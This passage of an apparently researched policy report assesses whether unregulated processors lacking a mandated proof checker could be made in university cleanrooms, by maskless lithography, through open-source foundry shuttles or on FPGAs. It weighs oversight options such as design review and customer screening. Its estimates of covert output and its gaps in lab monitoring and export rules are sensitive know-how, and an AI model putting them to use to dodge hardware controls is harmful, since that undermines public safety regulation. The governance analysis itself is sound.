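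The biggest obstacle is that shared labs don't run the same process every day. A commercial fab repeats one recipe thousands of times and corrects it whenever the measurements drift. In a university lab, the recipe changes with each experiment, and the student who knows it best soon graduates. Researchers at Fudan seem to have reached the same conclusion. One of them, Bao Wenzhong, founded a company in February 2025 to develop WUJI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026). China Daily reported that its dedicated production line in Shanghai would start full-scale production by June 2026.

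### One lab's output in a year

A small team that finishes one 100 mm wafer a week, or 50 a year, would spend most of its time on cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection. Lithography would take only about 60 hours a year, assuming ten layers per wafer and about seven minutes per layer, the speed of the Illinois maskless writer.

A wafer has room for about 600 controllers of 10 square millimeters each. At MAGIC-1000's density, each controller could hold about 90,000 transistors, enough for a simple processor and a little memory. How many controllers work depends on the defect density. Fudan's register result implies roughly 40 fatal defects per square centimeter, if faults are spread evenly over the chip, compared with about 5.5 at Motorola in 1974.

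| Chip | Chips per wafer | Assumed quality | Share that works | Working chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan's WUJI | 24 | Fudan's single-transistor yield | 0.9% | about 11 |
| Controller, 10 mm² | 600 | Fudan's defect density | 2% | about 550 |
| Controller, 10 mm² | 600 | Motorola's in 1974 | 57% | about 17,000 |
| Accelerator, 800 mm² | 5 | Motorola's in 1974 | effectively none | 0 |

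The two controller estimates are rough and differ by a factor of 30. Silicon wafers have far fewer defects than films of molybdenum disulfide, so a silicon process should have a lower defect density than Fudan's. But smaller transistors are vulnerable to smaller specks of dust, and Motorola had the advantage of a full-time production line. No academic lab appears to have tried to make processors in these numbers. Still, a few hundred working controllers a year looks achievable for a competent team with its own tools, enough for a few hundred drones or valves. More wafers would increase controller output in proportion, but even a million wafers would not help with accelerators.

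### Japan's Minimal Fab

Japan has tried to build a production line for this kind of small order. Shiro Hara, of the government research institute AIST, proposed the Minimal Fab, in which every machine has the same size cabinet, about 30 cm wide and 1.4 m tall. The wafers are half an inch across, and each travels between machines in a sealed capsule. Only the capsule and the inside of each machine have to be clean, so the line can stand in an ordinary room. A mirror-array projector exposes the pattern without a mask. A complete line was meant to cost about 500 million yen (roughly $3 million), a thousandth of the cost of a large fab.

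This solves several of the university lab's problems. Each machine does one job on one size of wafer, and an operator does not need to touch the wafer. The machines process one wafer at a time, with a target of about a minute per step. At that rate, a line with one exposure machine running nonstop can finish at most about 50,000 ten-layer wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about seven controllers of 10 square millimeters, so the line can make at most about 350,000 controllers a year if they all work.

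Real output would be far lower, because some steps, such as growing an oxide, take much longer than a minute. A half-inch wafer also has only 1/64 of the area of a 100 mm one. Japanese companies sell the machines, and groups have used them to make CMOS transistors and simple circuits with features of around a micrometer. That technology suits sensors and basic controllers. An 800-square-millimeter accelerator would not fit on the wafer, whose area is about 120 square millimeters.

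### Would anyone notice a chip project?

Shared labs monitor their users fairly closely, mainly for safety and to protect the equipment. Staff train people before letting them use a tool, decide which metals may go into each machine, and control the acids and gases. Since most labs bill by the hour, the booking system also records who used which tool and for how long. A team that processed a wafer every week for a year would show up clearly in those records, and other users would complain about the wait.

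Making a processor is normal in a university cleanroom, so staff would have no reason to object to the project. They could not tell whether the design includes a proof checker without studying the wafer carefully. An outside mask shop receives a copy of the layout, but with a maskless writer the user just loads a file. The Illinois lab reports that most of its customers have switched to maskless methods or are doing so.

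Export rules don't fill this gap, because they restrict who may learn about controlled technology and have little to do with what an authorized user makes. US law treats the release of such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, with a broad exemption for research meant for publication. To catch an unregulated chip, a lab would have to ask for the design and have somebody check it, which shared facilities don't normally do.

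A secret project would also have to keep its own people quiet. Penn State names 15 people who worked on its one-instruction computer. A professor with a private lab could avoid the booking system and the other users, but would still need perhaps as many people.

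## Can fine patterns be printed without the restricted lithography machines?

Several kinds of machine can print lines as fine as those from the best lithography scanners, but none has yet made advanced chips in volume. Most are too slow, and the rest leave too many defects or exist only as prototypes. Making a few hundred controllers requires neither fine lines nor fast printing, so these machines are much more useful for that than for making accelerators.

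### Why lithography is the bottleneck

Lithography limits a chipmaker more than any other step because it sets the size of the transistors, every layer needs it, and very few companies make the best machines. The restricted machines are ASML's EUV scanners and the better immersion DUV scanners from ASML and Nikon. *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (LaPedus) puts the price of an EUV scanner at $180 million. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch et al., 2025) puts it at $225 million and estimates that one scanner can produce more than $650 million worth of wafers a year.

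The restricted machines are also very fast. An optical scanner prints one layer of a 300 mm wafer in about 15 seconds (Mack 2019, *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*) because it projects roughly 100 billion pixels through the mask at once. Most alternatives have to draw the pattern bit by bit.

### How long an electron beam takes

An electron-beam writer focuses electrons into a beam a few nanometers wide and steers it across the wafer, switching it on and off to draw the pattern in the resist without a mask. Research models typically cost a few million dollars, and LaPedus mentions one from the German company Raith with a resolution below 5 nm.

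A short formula gives the writing time:

exposure time = dose × area / current

The dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per unit of area, and 100 microcoulombs (µC) per square centimeter is a typical value. At a current of 1 nanoampere (nA), which suits fine detail, one square centimeter takes

(100 × 10⁻⁶ C/cm² × 1 cm²) / 10⁻⁹ A = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters, so a single layer would take over two years. The table shows the time per layer at higher currents and the same dose.

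| Total current | Controller (10 mm²) | Accelerator (800 mm²) | 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nA | 2.8 hours | 9 days | 2.2 years |
| 100 nA | 100 seconds | 2.2 hours | 8 days |
| 1 µA | 10 seconds | 13 minutes | 20 hours |
| 20 µA | 0.5 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 hour |
| 200 µA | 0.05 seconds | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |

These times assume that the beam covers the whole area. Real layers leave part of it blank, which saves time, but moving the wafer between patches uses up some of the time saved.

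Older single-beam machines take one to two weeks per wafer, according to TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production*. That rate corresponds to a beam current of about 60 to 120 nA. Raising the current further is difficult because the electrons repel each other, which spreads the spot. At 100 nA, 100 controllers with ten layers each would need about 28 hours of beam time, which is easily within reach of a lab that owns an electron-beam writer.

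### Many beams at once

Splitting the current among many beams avoids some of the blurring. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells a photomask writer that does this. The company's *Our products* lists 262,144 beams with a total current of at most 1 µA, or about 4 trillionths of an ampere per beam. Since writing time depends on the total current, these beams together are only about ten times as fast as one strong beam, though they draw much finer detail than that beam could.

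The company says writing a mask takes under ten hours. A mask carries the pattern at four times its final size, so its patterned area is about 137 square centimeters, and the formula gives 3.8 hours at 100 µC per square centimeter. Mask resists often need a higher dose, which takes longer to write, so the two figures agree reasonably well. The latest IMS machines have 590,000 beams, according to Technikum Wien, a university in Vienna. Chipmakers already rely on electron beams for their most advanced masks. They write each mask once, slowly, and a scanner then copies its pattern onto thousands of wafers.

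The Dutch company Mapper tried to print patterns without a mask. Its FLX-1200 used 65,000 electron beams to expose one 300 mm wafer an hour, according to the company's own summary in *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019). At a dose of 100 µC per square centimeter, that rate would require a total beam current of 20 µA, although a more sensitive resist would need less. In the published tests, however, the machine exposed only 100 5-mm squares in just under an hour, about 3.5% of a wafer. The lines were 60 nm wide, and one layer lined up with another to within 25 nm.

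The French research institute Leti used Mapper's machine to pattern one layer of connections in a standard 40 nm chip process, as described in MCADCafe's *Leti and Mapper Develop Individualized Chips with Maskless Lithography in CMOS Process* (2018). The aim was to protect against counterfeits by giving every chip a unique pattern, which a mask cannot do. Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018, and ASML bought its assets, according to eeNews Europe.

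The California company Multibeam is now the main seller of multi-beam machines for wafers. Its new MBX model has about 18 separate electron columns and a resolution of 30 nm, and the company claims it is ten times as fast as a single-beam machine. If the comparison is with a 100 nA beam, a full wafer would take about 20 hours per layer. Multibeam (2026) announced that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan had ordered a machine for delivery in 2027, to use for research and for wiring chips together. The contract manufacturer SkyWater bought an earlier model. Silicon Semiconductor's *SkyWater invests in MEBL* lists that model's uses as anti-counterfeit codes, sensors and other specialized parts. Multibeam isn't aiming at leading-edge processors.

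A Russian team claims much higher speeds. TechRadar reports that the team has built and tested an electron source with many separate tips and expects a finished machine to expose a wafer in five to seven minutes. At the usual dose, that speed would require a current of about 200 µA, 200 times that of the IMS mask writer. With 10 nm pixels, the machine would also have to set about two trillion pixels on or off each second. The team has built only the source so far and expects a working prototype to take about three years.

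### Tennant's rule

In the 1990s the researcher Donald Tennant compared many ways of making small patterns and found that the finer ones were dramatically slower. His rule is

area written per second = k × R⁵

where R is the width of the smallest feature and k depends on the technology. Halving the feature size makes writing 32 times slower.

Two of the five powers are simple geometry, since pixels half as wide are four times as numerous. Mack explains the other three with statistics. Electrons or photons hit the resist at random, so if a pixel receives N hits on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N. Suppose a pixel fails when it gets less than half the average, and the maker accepts one failure in a billion, which is about six times the typical variation. Then

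N − 6√N = N/2, so N = 144

Each pixel needs about 144 hits, whatever its size. Halving a pixel's width and depth cuts its volume to an eighth, so it receives hits an eighth as fast and the beam has to stay on it eight times as long. The same area also holds four times as many of these smaller pixels, so writing it takes 32 times as long.

Newer tools have a much higher k. Semiconductor Engineering gives a value of 4.3 for 1995, with R in nanometers and time in seconds. For the IMS mask writer, which has 14 nm resolution and takes ten hours per mask, k works out to about 700,000. For an immersion scanner that prints 40 nm features in 15 seconds per wafer, it is about 46 million. But the fifth power still applies to electron beams, and Mack notes that finer patterns slow a multi-beam tool just as much as a single-beam one.

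For decades the rule did not limit optical scanners because their light was bright enough to supply plenty of photons. EUV light is dimmer and each photon carries more energy, so fewer photons arrive for the same dose. Mack estimates that when ASML raised the numerical aperture of its EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55, they needed 4.6 times as much light to keep the same speed at the finer resolution.

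### Lasers and micromirrors

Machines that draw with light are cheaper than electron-beam writers. They either scan a laser across the resist or project the pattern from an array of tiny mirrors, as the Hacker Fab stepper does. Commercial versions such as the Heidelberg MLA150 cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to Gonzalez and colleagues. At the speed the University of Illinois Materials Research Laboratory reports for its MLA150, patterning one layer with 1 µm features over an area the size of a 300 mm wafer would take about an hour.

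That is fine enough for a good controller. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors and used a 1 µm process.

Light can also draw finer lines, but very slowly. Optics & Photonics News' *Direct Laser Writing Boosts Resolution* describes a method in which one laser hardens the resist and another stops it from hardening at the edges. The method reached a resolution of 100 nm at 100 µm per second. At that speed, filling a square centimeter with lines 200 nm apart would take about 58 days, because the lines would total 500 meters.

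Other groups are trying to improve the projectors. AZoNano's *Researchers Integrate Phase Shift Mask Principles Into Programmable Maskless Lithography* (2026) reports an attempt to borrow a technique from ordinary scanners that sharpens edges by making light waves from neighboring parts of the pattern cancel each other. This could lower the k1 factor in the Rayleigh formula, but the wavelength and numerical aperture would still limit the resolution.

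### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography stamps the pattern into the resist. In Canon's version, an inkjet head places tiny drops of liquid resist on the wafer. The machine lowers a transparent template onto the drops, and the liquid fills its grooves. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist, the template lifts off, and the machine moves to the next patch. No lens forms the image, so the resolution depends on the template. Because each patch prints all at once, Tennant's rule applies to making the template but not to printing each wafer.

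Canon launched its FPA-1200NZ2C in October 2023 and shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a chip consortium, in September 2024 (Canon 2024). *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a presentation by a Canon engineer (Resnick 2026), gives the best recent measurements. Imprinted lines were as narrow as 20 nm. Imprinted layers lined up with layers from an immersion scanner to within about 2.4 nm on average, better than Canon's 4 nm specification. ASML's latest EUV machines achieve about 0.9 nm, according to Patel and colleagues.

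Defects are a bigger problem. Over five months of tests, the density of random defects peaked at 0.03 per square centimeter, and Resnick describes the day-to-day results as good enough for mass-producing 3D NAND, a type of flash memory. Memory chips have spare cells to replace faulty ones, but most of a processor's circuits have no spares. Suppose a chip had 20 imprinted layers, each with 0.03 fatal defects per square centimeter. From the imprinting alone, the yield would be

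- controller of 0.1 cm²: exp(−0.1 × 0.03 × 20) = 94%
- accelerator of 8 cm²: exp(−8 × 0.03 × 20) = 0.8%

This calculation uses the worst of Canon's results, and not every defect makes a chip fail. At a third of that defect density, about 20% of the accelerators would work.

A particle caught on the template is worse than a random defect because the template repeats the flaw on every patch it stamps. Templates also wear out, after 80 lots according to Resnick, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Canon therefore keeps a master written by electron beam and stamps working copies from it, at a target rate of four an hour. The master has the same dimensions as the finished pattern, so its errors carry over at full size, whereas a scanner shrinks them fourfold. Electron-beam inspection of the templates is too slow, and optical inspection misses the smallest flaws.

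Canon has not published a price, though Tom's Hardware reports that the equipment can cost much less than an EUV scanner. The only available speeds, 15 wafers an hour for a pilot machine of 2015–16 and 90 for the current model, come from a blog by the software vendor Patsnap, which is a weak source. Ninety an hour would be fast enough for volume production. But LaPedus reports that chipmakers use nanoimprint mainly for niche products. No chipmaker appears to have announced a processor made with Canon's machine.

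The Chinese nanoimprint company Prinano claims to have made photonic chips on 200 mm wafers without DUV lithography, at 90% lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips guide light instead of switching currents, and they usually have wider features and fewer layers to align than a processor. Even if the claim is accurate, it is weak evidence that nanoimprint could make accelerators.

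### X-rays

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can in principle print finer patterns. According to Patel and colleagues, researchers at MIT made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. The industry dropped it because ordinary optical lithography kept improving and X-rays are hard to produce and focus.

The American startup Substrate has revived X-ray lithography, using a particle accelerator as the source. The company claims that one exposure will be enough for any layer of a 2 nm chip and that its alignment error is at most 1.6 nm, somewhat worse than ASML's. So far it has released images of resist or etched patterns, with lines 12 nm wide separated by 24 nm gaps, and it has exposed wafers with the help of US national laboratories. It also claims that its wafers will cost half as much as existing ones, but Patel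 and colleagues estimate a saving of 25% under the most favorable assumptions. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they write that the analysts who worked on their article had no access to the confidential material.

Outside analysts are more doubtful. Hutcheson's *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025) notes that Substrate had raised $100 million and had no product for sale, and Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) says the company faces "long odds". X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the transistors beneath, and a picture of fine lines would not show that damage. Substrate plans to run the machines in its own fab, so other chipmakers could not buy them. Customers might submit designs in 2028 at the earliest.

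Other accelerator projects are at a similar stage or have different aims. Inversion Semiconductor is also pursuing X-ray lithography (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*). xLight was trying to raise $350 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*), but it makes only a light source, which would feed up to 20 ASML scanners, so a buyer would still need the scanners. An accelerator large enough to serve a fab is also poorly suited to a secret fab.

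### Atom beams

Atoms behave as waves, as light does, and slow helium atoms have a wavelength of 0.1 nm or less, over 100 times shorter than that of EUV light. In atom lithography, each atom carries stored energy and releases it when it hits the resist. Petra, Feenstra and colleagues used this method to make parallel lines 100 nm wide in gold in an eight-minute exposure (*Nanolithography with metastable helium atoms in a high-power standing-wave light field*). They steered the atoms with a laser, which produces regular stripes but not a circuit.

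The mask has to be a thin sheet with real holes in it, because the atoms cannot pass through solid material. Cutting out the shape of the circuit would not work, because some parts would fall out. Instead, the mask is a hologram, a pattern of tiny holes that makes the atom waves combine into the right image on the other side. Researchers have formed patterns this way with neon atoms and 30 nm holes, according to *On the optimal design of grid-based binary holograms for matter wave lithography* (2017). *Atom binary holography at a finite distance* (2022) works out how to place the mask close to the wafer and argues that it could then print arbitrary patterns at nanometer scale.

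The Norwegian startup Lace Lithography wants to sell machines for atom-beam lithography. Cherney and Nellis report that its beam is about 0.1 nm wide, but that figure matches the wavelength of the atoms. Printed lines would be much wider, and their width would depend on the resist and the holes in the mask. Lace has built prototypes, raised $40 million and aims to have a test tool in a pilot fab around 2029, according to The Next Web (2026). It has not published figures for speed, alignment or defects, and nobody has made a working chip with an atom beam.

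### From a fine line to a chip

The dozens of layers in a modern chip have to line up. A common rule of thumb is that the alignment error can be at most a tenth of the feature size, so layers with 20 nm features must be aligned to within about 2 nm. Heating the wafer between layers distorts it unevenly, and even a perfect exposure cannot fully correct for that.

Machines that draw in small patches also have to join them. One of the Illinois lab's electron-beam writers draws 10 nm lines, but its patches are typically 0.1 mm wide and can be misaligned by up to 40 nm where they meet. A 10 nm wire that crosses such a boundary might not connect. Designers can widen the wires at the joins, but this loses some of the density gained from the fine beam.

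Etching can make rough edges rougher, and gases don't easily reach the bottom of a trench ten times as deep as it is wide. Fabs also need to find faults quickly enough to correct the process, but the only tools that can detect defects of a few nanometers themselves use slow electron beams. A maker who solved lithography would still face all of these problems at accelerator scale. They are much milder at 1 µm, where an alignment error of 100 nm is tolerable.

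### Which methods suit which maker

Mirror-array and laser writers suit small numbers of controllers best because they are affordable, need no masks and print features of about 1 µm. Single-beam electron writers also work and can draw smaller transistors. For larger numbers, an ordinary secondhand stepper with masks is simpler than anything described here, since it is faster and chipmakers have used steppers for decades. Nanoimprint could also make controllers in volume.

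Mask writers would be too slow to make accelerators in large numbers. Suppose a state adapted IMS mask writers to write directly on wafers and used them for only the 20 finest layers of an 800-square-millimeter chip. At ten hours per mask-sized area, each layer would take about 35 minutes per chip. Exposing those layers for 25,000 working chips, the number used to train GPT-4, would take about 74 machines running nonstop for a year, assuming a 45% yield. A scanner that took 15 seconds per layer for a whole wafer could make the same exposures in about three days. Nanoimprint is the only alternative on the market that comes close to the necessary speed, but its defect rate and alignment are not yet good enough.

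Export controls already cover many of these machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of sensitive technology, lists X-ray exposure machines and imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less. It also lists electron-beam writers for wafers if the beam is 15 nm or narrower or the alignment error is under 27 nm. Canon's machine and the better research writers meet those criteria, so exporting them generally requires a license. The list does not cover mirror-array and laser writers that print 1 µm features on wafers. Atom beams are too new to have their own entry. In August 2026, however, the British government issued a final order under its investment-security law on Lace's purchase of atom-beam patents from the University of Birmingham, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual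 property* (2026). Such an order can block a deal or impose conditions on it.

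## Could someone simply order a custom chip from a foundry?

Someone could order a custom chip from a foundry if the chip is a controller. A *foundry* is a fab that makes chips to its customers' designs, and several now take orders from students and hobbyists. A single chip costs a few hundred euros, and a batch of 1,000 can cost as little as $2,000. These services cannot make a useful AI accelerator. They also depend on fabs that a government could order to reject any chip without a safety check. Such an order would be hard to enforce because foundries check only whether they can manufacture a design, not what it does.

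### One order, step by step

A custom chip traditionally costs millions of dollars, and the customer usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the process design kit, according to *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design*. Anyone can download an open kit without signing one. A multi-project wafer shuttle lowers the price by splitting the cost of masks and wafers among many designs. Tiny Tapeout, which has organized shared runs since 2022, also fits hundreds of tiny designs onto each chip.

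A run that closed in September 2026 includes a 32-bit processor called NanoV. It uses RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor executes. Tiny Tapeout's *NanoV RV32E one-tile RISC-V processor* describes NanoV as a smaller version of an earlier design by Michael Bell.

The designer writes the circuit as code. Free software converts the code into logic gates from SkyWater's 130 nm kit, places the gates and draws the wires between them. It then outputs a layout file that lists every shape on every layer. Customers buy space in tiles. According to Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*, a standard tile measures about 160 by 100 µm and holds about 1,000 gates. NanoV fits into one tile because its designer left out the multiplier and the serial port. A tile's gates contain several thousand transistors, a number comparable to the 6502's, in roughly a thousandth of that chip's area.

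Software then checks the layout in two ways. *Design-rule checking* compares the widths and gaps with the foundry's limits. *Layout-versus-schematic checking* confirms that the shapes form the same circuit as the designer's file. Tiny Tapeout merges all 242 designs on the run into one chip with a selector that switches between them. That chip takes up one slot on a larger shuttle. A mask shop makes the photomasks, SkyWater processes the wafers, and suppliers cut them up and package the chips.

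Each kit contains one chip on a circuit board. JKU Linz's *Austrochip 2025* lists the kit at €300 plus €15 for shipping, and a workshop place that included one tile at €195. At those prices, an order like NanoV costs about €500, or somewhat less without the workshop. Tiny Tapeout expects to ship this run's chips in April 2027, seven months after the run closed.

NanoV runs at 12 megahertz. It works on one bit at a time, so each instruction takes at least 32 clock cycles, which limits it to about 375,000 instructions a second. That is more than 10,000 times as fast as Fudan's WUJI, and fast enough to control a valve or a simple motor. Tiny Tapeout's *Tiny32 RV32IM Zephyr-target SoC* describes a larger design on the same manufacturing run that is meant to run Zephyr, an operating system for small devices.

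### A thousand chips for $2,000

The SkyWater kit, which Google helped release, was the first open kit from a commercial foundry. Google paid for the first shared run in 2021, which included 40 designs, according to SkyWater and Efabless' *First Google-Sponsored MPW Shuttle Launched at SkyWater* (2021). RISC-V International reports that first-time chip designers submitted 60% of the designs.

Two other open kits followed. The German research institute IHP offers a 130 nm process. The German government paid for its first open runs, so customers could only borrow the chips, for up to two years and only in the EU or Switzerland (Tiny Tapeout, 2025). GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, offers a 180 nm microcontroller process, which it runs in Singapore.

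The GlobalFoundries kit is the most useful for making controllers in quantity. The startup wafer.space sells 1,000 copies of a customer's own design for $2,000 to $8,000, depending on chip size and how early the customer orders. The chips arrive bare, and mounting them all on small circuit boards costs another $1,500. The cheapest option has 1.73 square millimeters for logic inside its standard ring of connections. GlobalFoundries' process fits about half as many gates into a given area as SkyWater's, so the chip has room for about 50,000 gates, or 50 processors of NanoV's size. A university lab with Fudan's defect density would need almost two years to make 1,000 working controllers.

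wafer.space's customers have already made a processor that can run Linux and a replacement for the Z80, a popular processor from the 1970s. The second run includes SlugTPU, a small AI accelerator with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers and 2 kilobytes of memory for data.

These services can also disappear. Halfacree reports in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that Efabless, which managed the SkyWater runs, shut down in early 2025 because of "funding challenges". At the time, one of Tiny Tapeout's runs was awaiting packaging and another was still in the fab, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down*. The chips that were awaiting packaging shipped in December 2025, 15 months after their run had closed. Tiny Tapeout estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume to get the same price without Efabless.

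Two people from Efabless then started ChipFoundry (2025), which bought the old company's patents and technology and restarted the SkyWater runs. Tiny Tapeout notes that each run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half of the slots. The design software company Cadence also began offering SkyWater runs, and wafer.space began offering runs at GlobalFoundries. The market has recovered well. Tiny Tapeout's runs that closed in 2026 had carried almost 2,000 designs by early December.

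### How much skill it takes

Free software now automates most of the work that once required a trained layout engineer. At a 2026 University of Sheffield workshop open to people with no experience, more than 120 students from ten universities each went from an idea to a finished layout in one afternoon. Most circuits at this level are far simpler than a processor, but students build processors too. IEEE UofT ASIC's *SimProc* describes an 8-bit processor that a University of Toronto student wrote from scratch, based on an example from a lecture course.

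AI makes designing a chip easier still, because circuits can be described in code, which language models write well. In a forum thread, *Shutdown Notice* (2025), a researcher recalls working with Efabless on what he calls the first chip that ChatGPT wrote. This is only an anecdote, and the model was much older than today's. AI's help also matters less for a customer who wants a controller, because they can use an existing design. NanoV's license lets anyone copy and change the design, which is how the one-tile version came about.

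Testing is still difficult because fixing a mistake in a chip requires another order and takes most of a year, rather than the minutes it can take to fix one in software.

### Accelerators need a different kind of order

The largest chip wafer.space offers has room for roughly 400,000 gates, or a few million transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. More advanced shared runs exist, but Europractice, a European service for universities and companies, lists GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process at €17,250 to €18,975 per square millimeter. At that price, an 800-square-millimeter chip would cost around €14 million, and the buyer would get only a batch of prototypes made on a process well behind the H100's.

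Anyone who wants tens of thousands of accelerators has to order them directly from one of the few leading foundries. An order that large is easy to notice, but the foundry can still be wrong about who is behind it. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design company Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei accelerator. US rules barred Huawei from buying such chips.

A US export rule issued in January 2025 tried to close this gap. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company designed it or either the fab or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This kind of check suits accelerators because counting transistors is much easier than working out what they do, but it would not work for controllers, which are all small.

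### What a foundry could learn from a layout

For a controller, a regulator could require every processor to contain an approved proof checker and forbid foundries from making masks for one that doesn't. Tiny Tapeout could already apply such a rule because its *Terms and Conditions* let it refuse any design, though they don't require it to review what a design does. Tiny Tapeout publishes every design, so outsiders can inspect them, but wafer.space lets customers keep theirs private.

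The existing automated checks would not help. *Mathematical Foundations of AI-Based Secure Physical Design Verification* (2025) points out that design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks cannot tell a trustworthy circuit from a malicious one. Both checks would pass a flawless processor that lacks a proof checker.

A foundry could learn much more if it tried. Layout-versus-schematic checking already uses software to extract every transistor and connection from a layout. Software can then recognize the gates, which usually come from the foundry's own library. Working out which gates form an adder, a register or a lock is harder and takes more expert work as the design grows.

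Chip designers defend against this kind of analysis. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* covers split manufacturing, in which one fab makes the transistors and another adds the upper wiring, so that the first never sees the whole circuit. Even then, an attacker can guess many of the missing wires because connected parts tend to be close together. A 2026 publication from Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research, also surveys logic locking, which makes a chip work properly only after its owner loads a secret key, and camouflaging, which makes different gates look alike.

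Unlike a thief, a regulator can ban these tricks and demand the source code. It could also require the designer to supply a proof that no instruction runs without the checker's approval. A computer could verify the proof, and layout-versus-schematic checking would check that the finished layout matches the design the proof covers. This would apply Tegmark and Omohundro's idea to the chip's own design, and it could work well for customers who admit they are ordering a processor.

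The harder problem is deciding which designs need a checker. NanoV reads its program from a separate memory chip, so its layout is the same whether it runs a thermostat or a weapon. Other controllers are fixed circuits with no program. The same manufacturing run includes a pump controller and a circuit for avoiding obstacles, and either could be part of an ordinary machine or a dangerous one. A rule that covered only processors would miss these circuits, but a rule that covered every design would require a proof checker even for a student's blinking display. That checker would probably be many times larger than the display circuit and would not fit into a tile.

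Reviewing designs by hand would also be expensive. If an engineer needed one day per design, reviewing Tiny Tapeout's 2026 runs would take about nine years of full-time work. A day of an engineer's time costs about as much as the whole NanoV order, so review would roughly double the price.

### Verifying the plant

Research on verifying chip production mostly deals with a different threat. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) ask how a buyer or a foreign government can be sure that nobody has tampered with an approved chip between design and the end of production. They conclude that no single technique is enough. They recommend layering several defenses, applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips, and having neutral outside bodies verify the results without exposing companies' secrets.

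Earlier experiments support their caution. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested defenses against a foundry that secretly adds circuits. It used more than 60 layouts and four kinds of tampering, and every defense left the chip open to attack.

With an unregulated chip, however, the foundry may be honest and make exactly what the customer ordered. The finished chip would then match its approved design, so any problem would be found only by checking the design itself. Verifying the plant would still catch staff who made extra chips or swapped in an unapproved layout.

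The strictest version of this would suit a plant that makes one accelerator for months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking a plant's machines to one approved design, so that an international inspector would have to authorize any change. Inspectors would also watch through cameras and compare detailed images of the chips with the design. For a shared run, inspectors would have to approve hundreds of new designs.

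### Screening customers

Foundry services can identify who is ordering a chip more easily than what it is for, and they already do some screening. Tiny Tapeout excludes sanctioned people and countries but relies on customers to declare their own status. Science Corporation, another supplier, has buyers promise not to use its products for prohibited military purposes. NW-AI Hub (2026), a US research consortium, is much stricter. Its 28 nm shuttle accepts only US entities, reviews every proposal and forbids sending the chips abroad. It can do this because it expects only 20 to 25 projects per run.

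The case for screening is strongest for services like wafer.space, where one customer gets 1,000 identical chips. Checking the identity and stated purpose of everyone who orders such a batch would cost little compared with the order, leave a record for investigators, and discourage criminals who need to stay anonymous. Only three foundries make chips designed with the open kits, so a regulator could cover this whole market by dealing with a handful of companies in the US, Germany and Singapore.

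Screening has gaps, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that a single cloud provider can easily check its customers' identities, but that a customer can split its work among several providers or countries. Chip buyers could split their orders in the same way unless foundries shared their records. Many other fabs can make controllers, including some in countries that might not adopt the rule. A front company with a plausible product would also be hard to spot, as TSMC's experience shows.

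Everyone who buys a chip from a Tiny Tapeout run gets all the designs on it, so screening only the person who submitted NanoV would miss the other customers who receive a copy.

Education and research would bear much of the burden of screening customers. One Tiny Tapeout run in 2023 had 143 projects from over 30 countries (Tiny Tapeout, 2023), and a rule like NW-AI Hub's would have excluded most of those countries. Even a simple identity check would be a burden for a workshop that takes 120 students from idea to layout in an afternoon. A sensible compromise would exempt orders for a single chip and screen orders for hundreds, since one slow processor adds little to what a person can already buy. A customer refused by every foundry could still load the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure after purchase. Tiny Tapeout's *FPGA Development Kit* costs €90.

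## Can reprogrammable chips replace custom ones?

A cheap reprogrammable chip (FPGA) can do the work of a custom controller, and in a few minutes its owner can turn it into a processor with no safety check. Large FPGAs can run language models of moderate size, but they do far less arithmetic than GPUs, so training even GPT-4 on them would take about a million cards. A regulator could require new FPGAs to load only approved designs, but having the chip itself evaluate an unfamiliar design would be much harder.

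### How an FPGA works

An FPGA is mostly a grid of identical logic blocks joined by programmable wiring. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes the typical block as a lookup table and a flip-flop. A *lookup table* is a tiny memory that holds the right output for every combination of its inputs. Adding two bits and a carry, for example, takes two tables with three inputs each:

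| Inputs | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A chain of 32 such pairs adds two 32-bit numbers. Changing the 16 stored bits in a pair turns the same hardware into a different circuit. A *flip-flop* holds one bit until the next clock tick, which lets a circuit work in steps.

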